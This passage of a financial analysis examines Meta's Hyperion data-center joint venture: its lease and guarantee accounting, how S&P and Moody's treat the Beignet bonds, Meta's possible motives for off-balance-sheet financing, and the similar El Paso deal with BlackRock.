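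Meta would record a liability of about $10.8 billion in 2029 whether the leases are classified as operating or finance, because a tenant measures the rent it owes in the same way for both. With operating leases, Meta would report an even expense of $3.08 billion a year in its income statement. With finance leases, the expense would be about $3.3 billion in the first year and $2.9 billion in the fourth, because interest is highest at the start. Analysts are also more likely to count a finance lease as debt.

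The label could matter more for the land and unfinished buildings that Meta transferred to the venture in 2025 and agreed to rent back. Under US rules, such a transfer does not count as a sale if the seller's new lease is a finance lease, so the seller must keep the property on its balance sheet and treat the cash it received as a loan. For Meta, that could have affected about $4.3 billion of property and $2.55 billion of cash. Companies formally classify a lease when it begins, but Meta presumably had to form a view on the classification in October 2025 to treat the transfer as a sale.

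### The $45.99 billion

A company must disclose the most it could lose on a VIE it does not consolidate. Meta gives no separate amount for its future payments into the venture, so the table again shows them as the remainder. The rent and guarantee in the December column are assumed to be the same as in March.

| Component | December 2025 | March 2026 | On the balance sheet in March |
|---|---|---|---|
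| Meta's stake | $1.83 billion | $2.37 billion | Yes, as an asset |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | $12.31 billion | No |
| Guarantee | About $28 billion | About $28 billion | No |
| Future payments into the venture | About $3.8 billion | About $3.3 billion | No |
| **Total** | **$45.95 billion** | **$45.99 billion** | **$2.37 billion** |

The remainder is approximate because Meta rounds the guarantee. Over the quarter, Meta's stake grew by $0.54 billion while future payments fell by about $0.5 billion, so Meta was probably paying its share of construction. The increase in the stake almost exactly matches the $544 million Meta spent on stakes in private companies that quarter. The total hardly changed because each payment reduces what Meta has still promised to pay and adds the same amount to its stake, which it could also lose.

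Meta is very unlikely to lose the full $45.99 billion. It would have to finish paying for its share of the campus, pay four years of rent and leave every building in 2033. The buildings would also all have to be worth nothing, and the thresholds could not have fallen from their starting level. Even then, Meta would have had four years of use in return for its $12.31 billion of rent.

Meta would owe much less if the campus's value fell severely but less extremely. If the campus were worth half of its $27 billion development cost when Meta left in 2033, and the threshold were still $28 billion, Meta would owe $14.5 billion under the guarantee. If Meta renewed its leases instead, it would owe nothing under the guarantee at that point.

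Meta could also spend more than $45.99 billion. If it stays for 20 years at a flat rent, it will pay about $49 billion on top of the rent for the first four years. The $45.99 billion excludes that $49 billion and the cost of the servers Meta plans to install. Meta would probably pay the venture the most in total by staying, although its largest possible loss comes from leaving early.

### How Meta's other commitments have grown

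Hyperion's rent is a small part of what Meta has promised to pay landlords. In March 2026, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Its recorded liability for operating leases was $28 billion, though the figures are not strictly comparable because only the liability is discounted.

Meta's commitments under leases that had not begun rose to $278.99 billion by the end of June, BTW Media reported, and to $355.7 billion by the end of September, according to *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The total almost doubled in the six months to September. If the September total includes Hyperion's first-term rent, that rent makes up about 3.5% of it.

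Rijo reported that Meta also had $454.52 billion in other contracts it could not cancel, most related to AI infrastructure. They covered purchases such as cloud computing, electricity for data centers, virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. The amount due in 2027 had risen to about $121.4 billion, from $81.7 billion three months earlier. By comparison, Meta's recorded long-term debt was about $80.9 billion.

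金融界 also cites the Wall Street strategist Larry McDonald, who put Meta's off-balance-sheet financing at about $600 billion, up from about $35 billion. A total that large presumably includes rent and purchases for many years ahead. Most of these commitments are for things Meta has yet to receive, whereas the Hyperion bonds represent money that lenders have already handed over. Meta will still have to pay if it needs less computing than it expected. As these commitments grow, Hyperion's four-year terms become more valuable, because Meta cannot exit many of the others early.

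## Do the rating agencies treat the debt as Meta's?

Neither S&P nor Moody's appears to have added Beignet's $27.3 billion of bonds to its measure of Meta's debt, even though S&P rated the bonds A+ largely because Meta had promised to pay the rent and guarantee the campus's value. The bonds are off Meta's balance sheet, but the agencies could still have counted them, because they calculate their own figure for what a company owes, its adjusted debt, which can include obligations that the accounts leave out.

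Before it closed the deal, Meta approached both agencies to make sure the structure wouldn't damage its rating, Ren wrote. The investment website TipRanks reported that both said it wouldn't for now. TipRanks also reported that Meta had obtained a private letter from the SEC confirming its accounting plan. Such a letter might reassure an auditor, but a rating agency doesn't have to follow the accounting treatment.

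S&P rates Meta on the risk that Meta fails to pay its own creditors, and it rates the bonds on the risk that Beignet fails to pay the bondholders.

| | S&P | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | AA-, negative outlook (October 2026) | Aa3, stable outlook (February 2026) |
| Beignet's bonds | A+ (October 2025) | No rating |

AA- and Aa3 are equivalent grades, each the fourth-highest on its agency's scale.

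### How S&P reached A+

S&P Global Ratings treated Hyperion as a project rather than an ordinary company. In *Infrastructure 2.0*, a webinar on rating data centers, it applied its project finance criteria to Beignet. The criteria assess construction and operation separately, and a project's rating normally can't exceed that of a customer it could not replace.

According to a column in The Information, S&P's analysts considered the project itself fairly risky but found that Meta's backing reduced the risk. Meta reportedly promised to start paying rent on a fixed date and to cover large cost overruns, which protects lenders during construction. Its guarantee protects them if Meta later leaves.

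The bonds need this support because Beignet has little income to spare. Its income is reportedly about 1.12 times its bond payments, so a fall of 11% would leave it unable to pay in full. Beignet could earn an A+ rating with such a thin margin because a single highly rated company owes all the rent, whereas a landlord with many weaker tenants would struggle to do so.

The bonds still carry more risk than Meta's own debt, partly because the guarantee has unpublished conditions and depends on an estimate of the campus's value. A rating one step below Meta's reasonably accounts for those risks, provided the private contracts are as strong as S&P's rating implies.

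### Why S&P left the debt out of Meta's

The harder decision was whether to consolidate Beignet's debt, meaning count it as Meta's, when rating Meta. S&P acknowledged that the importance of a site like Hyperion to Meta's business "is normally a reason to consolidate", IFR reported. S&P decided against it because the structure gave Meta enough freedom to leave.

S&P also gave the guarantee no value in Meta's adjusted debt, citing in October 2025 "significant headroom between the RVG and a third-party appraisal value". An outside appraiser had valued the campus at well over the guaranteed amount, so S&P did not expect Meta to owe anything if it left. S&P added that it would keep watching and could change this "regardless of accounting treatment".

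If the appraisal was $35 billion, an invented figure, the campus would have to lose a fifth of that value to fall below the guarantee's starting threshold of $28 billion. If the threshold had fallen to $26 billion by 2033, the campus would have to lose about a quarter.

A high appraisal may also help explain why Meta could classify the Hyperion leases as operating leases, because the campus might have to be worth more than about $33.7 billion for them to qualify. A value that high would also give S&P a margin of about 20% over the $28 billion threshold.

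S&P counts leases much like debt, but IFR's account doesn't specify how many years of rent it would count. If S&P follows the lease term in Meta's accounts, dividing the 20 years into four-year terms greatly reduces the amount it counts. findvalue23 went too far in writing that this division prevents rating agencies from classifying the lease as debt.

### Can the guarantee protect lenders and cost Meta nothing?

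S&P counted Meta's guarantee in favor of Beignet's lenders but didn't count it against Meta. These judgments can be consistent, because the guarantee could protect the lenders in a severe slump even if Meta will probably never have to pay.

However, an insurer sets money aside for the claims it expects across all its policies. S&P's figure of zero is convenient for a payment that is unlikely and hard to estimate, but the expected cost is zero only if the campus is certain to keep enough of its value.

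A more serious problem is that today's appraisal, made during a boom, is a poor guide to what Hyperion would be worth when the guarantee applied. Meta is most likely to leave if it needs less computing than it expected or if newer data centers suit it better. In those circumstances, other possible tenants would probably have less use for Hyperion too, which would lower its value.

The appraisal also depends on what the appraiser assumed about the tenant, because a campus with Meta paying $3.1 billion a year is worth more than the same campus empty. The value of the empty campus is the relevant one, since Meta can owe money only after ending or declining to renew a lease. The sentence IFR quotes from S&P doesn't show which value the appraiser used.

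S&P's reason for not consolidating has a similar weakness. If the campus is critical to Meta, Meta will probably renew its leases and owe far more than four years of rent, but the guarantee matters more if Meta might leave. S&P could defend leaving out both the later rent and the guarantee by assuming that Meta might leave and that the campus would still be valuable if it did. But that combination is favorable to Meta, and a rating is supposed to measure how a company would cope with unfavorable conditions.

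S&P cites the headroom as its reason. It did not respond to IFR's request for comment in February 2026, after Moody's had taken a more critical view. According to S&P Global Ratings, its project finance analysts had appeared at an event about the bonds with Naveen Sarma, its lead analyst for Meta's sector. The difference in treatment is therefore unlikely to have arisen because the two teams worked separately.

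### Moody's sees a gap in the accounts

In an opinion published on February 23, 2026, Moody's warned that a tenant like Meta could leave both its renewal rent and its guarantee off its balance sheet. David Gonzales, who co-wrote the opinion, told IFR that the accounting "is not in line with the expected economics of this transaction".

This concerns what Meta may still leave out after it moves in, so it doesn't contradict his defense of the accounting for leases that have not yet begun.

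Gonzales told IFR that Meta's February disclosures had prompted the more cautious view. But Meta had already published the initial rent and the size of the guarantee in its report for September 2025. The annual report that Moody's quoted added that payments under the guarantee were not probable and that Meta had recorded no liability. If that statement changed Moody's view, the agency was reacting to the accounting rather than to a change in the deal.

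Moody's also looked at leases across the five hyperscalers. At the end of 2025, the companies had committed to pay $969 billion in future rent, up from $465 billion a year earlier. These totals are undiscounted and cover all their leases, not just those for data centers.

| Future rent promised by the five hyperscalers | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leases already begun | $234 billion | $307 billion |
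| Leases not yet begun | $231 billion | $662 billion |
| **Total** | **$465 billion** | **$969 billion** |

Most of the increase came from leases that had not begun, which made up 68% of the total at the end of 2025. These leases came to $662 billion, or 113% of the companies' existing adjusted debt, which implies debt of about $586 billion. Moody's normally adds a lease to adjusted debt when the lease begins, so it expects a "material increase" in that debt in the coming years. The debt will rise by less than $662 billion because Moody's will count the discounted value of the payments.

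Hyperion's first four years of rent account for less than 2% of the $662 billion, but the project is a clear example of what that figure can omit. Because the figure follows accounting rules, it should leave out the other 16 years of possible rent and the guarantee.

Moody's also warned that leasing reduces a company's flexibility, because the company can't sell or borrow against a building it doesn't own. This concern applies more to leases of 15 or 20 years than to the Hyperion lease, which Meta can leave after four years.

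Moody's can add an ordinary financial guarantee to a company's debt at the value the company records for it, but Meta records nothing for the Hyperion guarantee. Moody's could instead make a "non-standard adjustment" based on the payments it expects, and it said it would probably adjust a company's debt if the recorded lease liability seemed too low. Gonzales said the agency would decide case by case.

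Moody's also wanted companies to tell investors more. It thought valuing the guarantee at close to zero was reasonable before Meta takes over the buildings. But investors would need to know if the expected payment later grew, even while Meta still thought it would probably stay.

### What the disagreement is worth

The agencies' methods can produce very different amounts of debt when the leases begin. The next table shows several ways to count Hyperion in mid-2029. The figures use the same flat rent and 5.5% discount rate as before, along with an illustrative assumption that Meta will then be earning $150 billion a year before interest, tax and depreciation. Leverage is debt divided by those earnings.

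| What the agency counts | Added debt | Added leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Four years of rent, with no value for the guarantee | $10.8 billion | 0.07x |
| Eight years of rent | $19.5 billion | 0.13x |
| Four years of rent and a $12 billion guarantee payment in 2033 | $20.5 billion | 0.14x |
| All of Beignet's bonds | $27.3 billion | 0.18x |
| Twenty years of rent | $36.8 billion | 0.25x |

The first row shows the result of S&P's treatment if S&P counts the same four years as Meta's accounts. The next two rows illustrate what Moody's might do with its own estimate of Meta's payments. The $12 billion payment comes from the earlier slump example and is worth $9.7 billion when discounted to 2029.

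If Moody's expected Meta either to renew once or to leave during a slump like this, it could add about $20 billion without having to predict which. That is nearly twice the amount in the first row. But if Meta left a campus that had kept its value, $10.8 billion would have been enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely Meta is to leave without owing anything.

In this example, even 20 years of rent would add debt equal to only a quarter of Meta's annual earnings, too little to change its finances much. IFR expected little immediate threat to the ratings of Meta, Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft. But it thought a stricter approach to the accounting could hurt Oracle, which had less room for extra debt because its rating was only two steps above junk.

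S&P and Moody's differed less in practice than IFR suggested. S&P had reserved the right to add the guarantee later, and Moody's had only warned that it might make an adjustment. Moody's was still more willing to question the structure, which S&P had already accepted.

### Why only S&P rated the bonds

Beignet hired S&P to analyze the deal, according to IFR. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, which gives agencies a reason to please them. According to the column in The Information, before the 2008 financial crisis S&P and Moody's had called mortgage securities full of risky loans some of the safest investments available. Moody's has the same conflict, since most of the issuers it rates pay it too, but it had no fee from Beignet to protect when it criticized the structure.

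Only S&P rated the bonds, so investors could not compare its view of the private contracts with another agency's. Moody's had criticized how Meta reports its obligations, and in a separate opinion piece, IFR suggested that this criticism explained why there was no second rating. The timing fits that explanation, but Moody's was not questioning whether Beignet can repay its lenders. If Moody's thought the debt was really Meta's, that would be a reason to rate Beignet's bonds closer to Meta's own rating.

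Meta could still have had a reason to avoid a second opinion, because an agency that rated the bonds highly on the basis of Meta's promises might also have counted those promises against Meta. No public evidence shows that Meta or Beignet avoided Moody's for this reason. David Tsui, a technology analyst at S&P, told The Information that S&P sees only the deals that come to it, and Moody's may not have been asked.

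The Information's columnist found S&P's detailed work on Hyperion encouraging, despite the conflict of interest. S&P rated the bonds below Meta, and it later became stricter about Meta itself. Both facts count against the idea that S&P gave its customers whatever they wanted, though neither proves that its judgment in October 2025 was right.

### What has happened to Meta's rating

Moody's affirmed Meta's Aa3 rating on February 27, 2026, four days after publishing its criticism, and kept the outlook stable. It cited Meta's leading position in digital advertising outside search and its roughly 3.6 billion daily users, according to Insider Monkey's *Meta Platforms Inc. (META)*. Its concern about the accounts evidently didn't change its view of Meta's ability to pay. Moody's does not appear to have changed Meta's rating since.

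Moody's has become more worried about the industry's borrowing. On November 30, 2026, it forecast that the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, would together spend more than $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027. It expected them to rely more on debt, which would increase the risks for banks, private credit funds and other investors, according to 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026).

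On October 30, 2026, S&P kept Meta's own rating at AA- but changed the outlook from stable to negative. A negative outlook means that S&P could lower the rating within about two years (IANS, *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns*, 2026).

S&P expected Meta's leverage to rise from about 0.1 times earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times as early as 2027. Leverage above 1.0 would put pressure on Meta's current rating. The 2025 figure is so low partly because S&P normally subtracts a company's spare cash from its debt. Estrada (2026), in *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*, attributed the increase largely to Meta's strategy of leasing data centers. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn*, reported that S&P forecast leverage of 1.3 times earnings by 2028.

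S&P was also concerned about Meta's own spending, which it expected to exceed the cash from its operations by $132 billion over the three years to 2028, almost five times what Beignet borrowed. It also doubted that Meta could earn money from AI as readily as its competitors, which can rent computing power to other companies. Meta disagreed, telling Fortune that its AI investments were already increasing engagement and improving returns for businesses.

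Hyperion probably contributed little to S&P's leverage forecast. Its leases don't begin until June 2029, so unless S&P counts them early, they fall outside the period in which it expects Meta to cross the limit. Meta's other leases are much larger in total, and many commit it for far longer than four years. Hyperion's structure may have kept one project out of Meta's measured debt for now, but it couldn't prevent the rest of Meta's expansion from affecting the company's rating.

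A downgrade of Meta would also affect Beignet's lenders. If S&P lowered Meta by one step, to A+, and kept the bonds one step below, their rating would fall to A. Beignet would still pay the same 6.58% coupon, but investors might pay less for the bonds. Meta's spending outside Louisiana could therefore hurt the lenders, because S&P's high rating of Beignet depends on Meta's credit.

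## Why would Meta pay more than it had to?

Meta could have borrowed the money for Hyperion itself. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, says the venture gives Meta flexibility, but the guarantee removes much of the financial benefit of being able to leave. Any savings on Meta's other borrowing probably don't cover the premium either. The deal made Meta's reported debt and capital spending smaller than they would otherwise have been. Meta took care to secure that accounting treatment, although it has never given this as its reason for the deal.

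### Could Meta have borrowed the money itself?

At the end of September 2025, about two weeks before Beignet priced its bonds, Meta had $44.4 billion in cash and marketable securities and $28.8 billion of debt, Li told analysts on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Meta had spent about $26 billion buying back its shares in the previous nine months, nearly as much as Beignet then borrowed. Meta reported that its operations generated $115.8 billion of cash in 2025, so the bond issue equaled less than three months of that cash.

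Investors were also willing to lend to Meta directly. That October, they ordered more than four times as many bonds as Meta sold. Meta (2026) reported that another bond sale, in the second quarter of 2026, raised $24.9 billion after costs. A shortage of money therefore can't explain the Hyperion deal.

Meta now has less money to spare. The table shows its financial position at the end of each quarter, in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending, which includes principal payments on finance leases.

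| | Sept 2025 | Dec 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and marketable securities | 44.4 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 90.3 | 82.5 |
| Long-term debt | 28.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 83.7 | 80.9 |
| Cash minus debt | 15.6 | 22.9 | 22.4 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| Free cash flow in the quarter | 10.6 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 0.8 | -2.1 |

Meta's operations continued to bring in between $30 billion and $36 billion every quarter over this period, but capital spending rose from $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $34.9 billion a year later, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Meta's free cash flow was negative in the latest quarter for the first time in more than a decade, according to Almazora (2026) in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*.

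Meta bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, and in October it announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock. Hoffman (2026) reported in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* that about $60 billion of that would be new nonvoting shares.

Meta probably expected some of this. On the October 2025 call, Li said capital spending would grow by a "notably larger" amount in 2026 than in 2025. A company that expects to borrow heavily for years may pay to keep one project off its books, even if it could easily fund that project itself.

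### The freedom to leave

Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, asked Li on that call how Meta viewed financing on and off its balance sheet. She replied that the Blue Owl venture gives Meta "long term optionality in supporting our future capacity needs", because those needs are large and uncertain.

Li has been consistent about this. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), she said the company was trying to "build in option value at many points" as it planned its computing. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), she said Meta was confident it could use all the capacity it could get in 2026 and 2027 but found later demand harder to predict. Hyperion's leases start in 2029, which falls in that later period.

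But Meta's executives have described ways to cope with too much capacity without leaving a campus. Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2025 that in the worst case Meta would slow new construction and grow into what it had already built. By July 2026, he said, other companies were offering to buy Meta's computing capacity for far more than it had cost. Li said data center buildings last a long time, so Meta can decide later how many servers to put in them. Meta would have that flexibility if it owned Hyperion. In January, Li had also listed better customization, greater efficiency and secure long-term supply among the advantages of investing in its own data centers.

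The guarantee is a bigger problem for Li's explanation. The table compares two cases in which Meta no longer wants the campus in 2033. In the first, Meta is a tenant and leaves. In the second, Meta owns the campus and sells it, having borrowed the same sum and repaid it at the same pace. The table assumes that the remaining debt and the guarantee's threshold are both $24.2 billion, and ignores Meta's 20% stake in the venture. The threshold for 2033 is invented, because Meta hasn't published it.

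| | Campus worth $30 billion | Campus worth $15 billion | Campus worth $15 billion, but the best offer is $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta owns the campus and sells it | Gains $5.8 billion | Loses $9.2 billion | Loses $12.2 billion |
| Meta rents the campus and leaves | Pays nothing | Pays $9.2 billion | Pays $9.2 billion |

Renting is cheaper only when the campus sells for less than its estimated value, because the guarantee depends on the estimate. Meta would then save $3 billion, but it would have paid about $2.3 billion in extra interest by 2033. If the campus kept its value, Meta would give up most of a $5.8 billion gain. A threshold above the remaining debt would make renting even more expensive. However, renting lets Meta leave without having to find a buyer, which has some value because few companies could take over a campus this large.

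Meta may also value the short leases for their effect on its accounts. They limit how much rent it must record, and S&P cited Meta's freedom to leave when deciding not to count Beignet's debt as Meta's. Li's explanation can therefore be sincere but incomplete. Meta signed leases of 18 to 20 years for other data centers in 2026, so it doesn't always insist on being able to leave early.

### Reaching other lenders

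Li gave a second reason on the October 2025 call, saying Meta's strong finances let it invest while "accessing additional pools of cost efficient capital". In July 2026, she said partnerships such as the El Paso venture with BlackRock were part of the same approach, as was using more debt to lower Meta's overall cost of capital.

"Cost efficient" is an odd description of bonds that cost over a percentage point more than Meta's own. It makes more sense compared with selling shares, because shareholders generally expect a higher return than lenders. Lenders supplied about 92% of Beignet's money, so the whole package was probably cheaper than new stock. But Meta's realistic alternative in October 2025 was to sell more of its own bonds.

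It's also doubtful that the lenders were new. Pimco and BlackRock are among the world's largest bond investors and can buy Meta's ordinary bonds whenever they like. If Shuli Ren is right that buyers of Beignet's bonds sold some of their Meta bonds to limit their exposure, part of the money moved from one Meta-backed bond to another.

The private sale spared Meta from having to sell both the Hyperion debt and $30 billion of its own bonds in the public market in the same month. Selling both publicly would probably have raised Meta's interest rate, but not by enough to match the premium.

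This reason may matter more for later deals. Investors placed fewer orders for Meta's bonds in April 2026 than in October 2025, and by the following autumn Meta was turning to shareholders. Almazora quoted analysts at the investment bank William Blair who expected investors "to continue to question the financing".

### How much would Meta have to save elsewhere?

Keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet could pay for itself by making the rest of Meta's borrowing cheaper. The premium on Beignet's bonds starts at about $0.31 billion a year. If Meta had $200 billion of other debt, the reduction in yield needed to cover that would be:

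0.31 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.16 percentage points

That example is generous, because $200 billion is about two and a half times Meta's long-term debt in September 2026. Most of Meta's bonds also pay a fixed coupon, so the deal can lower the cost only of bonds sold after it.

| Borrowing that becomes cheaper | Amount | Reduction in yield needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds Meta sold in October 2025 and April 2026 | $55 billion | 0.57 points |
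| All of Meta's long-term debt in September 2026 | $80.9 billion | 0.38 points |
| A larger future debt | $200 billion | 0.16 points |
| A larger future debt, with Blue Owl's estimated profit added to the premium | $200 billion | 0.21 to 0.26 points |

Meta's 20-year bonds carried a spread of 0.88 percentage points over Treasuries in October 2025. For the first row to be correct, borrowing the Hyperion money on Meta's own balance sheet would have had to raise that spread to about 1.45 points. That is hard to believe, because Meta could repay the debt with three months of operating cash flow.

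The 0.16 points in the third row is less far-fetched, since the spread on Meta's bonds due in 2054 rose by 0.2 points in October 2025 alone. But a rise of that size in a month when investors were nervous doesn't mean that another $27 billion of debt would cause a lasting one.

Meta's credit rating wasn't in danger when it made the deal, although supporting that rating is the most obvious way the deal could have reduced Meta's borrowing costs. Meta's debt almost tripled between September 2025 and June 2026, yet S&P kept its rating at AA- with a stable outlook until the end of October 2026. If Meta had borrowed and spent another $27.3 billion, its 2025 leverage would have been roughly 0.3 to 0.4 times earnings instead of 0.1, still far below S&P's limit of 1.0. These figures use operating cash flow as a stand-in for earnings.

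The debt would matter more now. S&P said leverage could reach 1.1 times earnings in 2027 if Meta's AI investments earn money more slowly than expected, according to 金融界's *标普将Meta评级展望调至负面，维持AA-评级并称其AI创收能力弱于同行* (2026). Beignet's bonds would add 0.18 to that ratio if Meta then earned $150 billion a year before interest, tax and depreciation. S&P may lower the rating if leverage stays above 1.0 and free operating cash flow is still negative after 2028. Keeping Hyperion out of the calculation could therefore help Meta if its leverage is close to 1.0.

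Even so, avoiding a downgrade may not be worth $0.31 billion a year. IANS noted that a one-step cut would still leave Meta's rating firmly investment grade. If the cut raised yields by 0.1 percentage points, it would cost $0.2 billion a year on $200 billion of debt, less than the premium on Beignet's bonds. Leasing also cannot protect the rating indefinitely. 金融界 reported that S&P cited Meta's $355.7 billion of future lease obligations as a further strain on its credit.

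### Smaller debt and higher free cash flow

Meta's long-term debt doubled in the last quarter of 2025, from $28.8 billion to $58.7 billion. If Meta had sold Beignet's bonds itself, the total would have tripled to about $86 billion. Its cash would have risen too, so debt minus cash would have changed little at first. But tripling its debt in three months would have attracted much more attention.

Li also told Squali that Hyperion's construction costs would no longer count as capital expenditure. Meta's 20% contributions would appear as "other investing cash flows", which Meta excludes from its measure of free cash flow.

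Meta probably contributed about $0.54 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the partners paid in proportion to their stakes, construction cost about $2.7 billion that quarter. If construction spending continued at that pace in the second quarter, counting all of it as Meta's capital spending would have reduced that quarter's free cash flow from $0.8 billion to about -$1.9 billion. Meta's first quarter of negative free cash flow in over a decade would then have come three months earlier.

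The benefit is temporary because the deal moves the cost of the campus from the years when it is built to the years when Meta uses it. From mid-2029, Meta will pay about $3.1 billion a year in rent, which will reduce its operating cash flow and therefore its free cash flow.

Shareholders follow these figures closely. Gerut described free cash flow as "a sore spot for Meta" and wrote that capital spending had made investors nervous. The premium is also small for a company of Meta's size. At the time of the sale, the extra interest was worth about $3.2 billion, based on the gap with Meta's 2053 bonds. That is about $1.25 for each of the 2.57 billion shares Meta reported for mid-2026, or a fifth of its earnings per share for a single quarter. If Meta sells the full $95 billion of stock it has planned, a 3.4% higher share price would raise an extra $3.2 billion. A share price increase of $1.25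 or 3.4% would be easier to achieve than a 0.57-point fall in bond yields, though there's no sign that the Hyperion deal raised Meta's share price.

No document or public statement shows that Meta intended to make its figures look better. Li openly described how capital spending was treated, so investors could adjust for it. But Meta reportedly consulted both rating agencies before closing the deal and obtained a letter from the SEC about the accounting. It is unlikely to have done this unless it cared how the debt would be treated. The senators who criticized the deal were probably right that appearance mattered to Meta, even if it was not the only motive.

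### Do investors see through the structure?

These savings all depend on investors treating Beignet's debt differently from Meta's, and Ren argues that fund managers don't. If every lender treated the two the same way, paying the premium wouldn't make Meta's borrowing any cheaper.

Early trading in Beignet's bonds partly supports Ren's argument, because buyers who accepted a yield close to that of Meta's own bonds were evidently relying on Meta to pay. But this doesn't prove that buyers of Meta's own bonds counted the $27 billion as Meta's debt when deciding what yield to demand. Fund managers' reported sales of Meta bonds are better evidence of that, though their size isn't clear from Ren's column.

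Accounting research also suggests that investors look beyond the balance sheet. In *Evidence that Market Participants Assess Recognized and Disclosed Items Similarly when Reliability is Not an Issue*, Bratten, Choudhary and Schipper (2013) found that leases recorded as liabilities and leases described only in the notes had a similar relationship with companies' cost of debt and equity. In *Operating Leases and Credit Assessments*, Altamuro and colleagues (2014) found that banks' loan rates fitted companies' finances better when the figures included off-balance-sheet leases.

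Some evidence, however, suggests that investors don't fully count debts kept off a company's balance sheet. *An Examination of the Cost of Capital Implications of FIN 46* (Callahan, Smith and Spencer, 2012) studied the 2003 rule that forced companies to consolidate more special purpose vehicles, and found that the cost of equity rose for affected companies relative to others. If investors had already counted the vehicles' debts in full, moving those debts onto the balance sheet should have made little difference. But the rule may also have given investors new information, so the result doesn't prove that they had been fooled.

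Hyperion is harder to assess than the ordinary leases in the first two studies because the guarantee's full terms are private. Lenders may therefore count most of the debt but not all.

The deal is much less likely to pay for itself if lenders already count some of the debt. If they count three-quarters of the $27 billion, the structure hides only the remaining quarter. Assuming yields rise in proportion to the debt that lenders count, hiding that quarter would save Meta 0.16 points on $200 billion only if counting all of the $27 billion, rather than none, would raise its yields by 0.64 points. That is almost three-quarters of the spread on Meta's 20-year bonds in October 2025.

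## Has the deal been copied, and who loses if demand for computing falls?

Meta repeated the deal in July 2026 with BlackRock in Blue Owl's place, and lenders charged nearly a percentage point more. Other technology companies also use separate entities to borrow for AI, but they divide the risks differently. If demand for computing fell and Meta left Hyperion, Meta would bear most of the loss even though it owns only a fifth of the campus. The bondholders would lose heavily only if Meta couldn't pay what it had promised.

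### The El Paso venture

The second campus is in El Paso, Texas. The borrower, Sopaipilla Investor, belongs to BlackRock's side of the venture, as Beignet belongs to Blue Owl's side in the Hyperion deal. S&P analyst Viviane Gosselin described the El Paso deal as almost a copy of the first, according to 赵 in *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*. Meta's published terms support her description.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
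|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Owners | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock's funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Computing capacity | 2 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Development costs | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Bonds | $27.3 billion, due May 2049 | $12.55 billion, due November 2048 |
| Yield at sale | 6.58% | 7.53% |
| Spread over Treasuries at sale | 2.25 points | 2.875 points |
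| Ratings | A+ from S&P | A+ from S&P, AA- from Fitch and KBRA |
| Leases | Four years, with four renewals | Four years, with four renewals |
| Rent begins | 2029 | 2028 |
| RVG threshold at the start | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |

The El Paso deal also helps explain the cash that Meta received from Hyperion. In El Paso, Meta is contributing property worth $2.3 billion, BlackRock is contributing $4.9 billion in cash, and the venture is paying Meta about $1 billion. That leaves $6.2 billion in the venture. BlackRock's 80% share is worth $4.96 billion, almost exactly what it is contributing. The payment therefore refunds Meta for contributing more than its 20% share of the assets, as the Hyperion payment also appeared to do.

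Sopaipilla borrowed more than BlackRock's $11.2 billion share of the development costs. Interest on the bonds is about $0.95 billion a year, and Meta pays no rent before 2028, so some of the extra money probably covers interest during construction.

赵 reported that in the El Paso deal, Meta must pay for cost overruns above 105% of the budget. findvalue23 gave the same limit for Hyperion, which makes the figure more credible. 赵 also described two weaknesses for lenders. Bondholders have no direct claim on the buildings, and Meta can end its leases without penalty if a serious accident delays the project by more than 18 months. Hyperion's contracts may contain the same exception, since the two deals are so alike.

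### What the price shows about lenders

The El Paso bonds yielded 7.534%, or 0.95 percentage points more than Hyperion's did when they were sold, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026). Treasury yields had risen by about 0.33 points in the meantime. The other 0.63 points are the extra return investors get for lending to this kind of project. With 20 equal yearly repayments, the El Paso debt will cost about $88 million a year more than it would have at Hyperion's rate.

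李 put the El Paso spread at 2.75 points, but 2.875 is probably right, because Gambale and Barbuscia (2026) reported in *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* that banks were marketing the bonds at that level. Hyperion's bonds were yielding about 0.4 points less than El Paso's, which puts their spread near 2.5 points, slightly wider than when Beignet sold them.

Investors ordered $20 billion of the El Paso bonds, or 1.6 times the amount on offer, while the average bond sale in 2026 drew orders for about four times the amount on offer. But the bonds did well once trading began, and their spread soon narrowed to about 2.6 points. So lenders were still willing to finance Meta's data centers, but they wanted a higher return. The first buyers gained less than the first buyers of Hyperion's bonds had, because the yield on Hyperion's bonds fell by a full point in the first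 week.

Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) is only partly right that lenders were charging more for the risks of individual projects and that Meta's own credit had not worsened. Meta was also paying more to borrow through its ordinary bonds. The five-year notes it sold in November 2026 pay 5.85%, more than the 5.44% that its bonds due in 2053 were yielding when Beignet borrowed. Two of the three agencies that rated the El Paso bonds also gave them AA-, the same rating S&P gives Meta, so those agencies saw little extra risk in the project.

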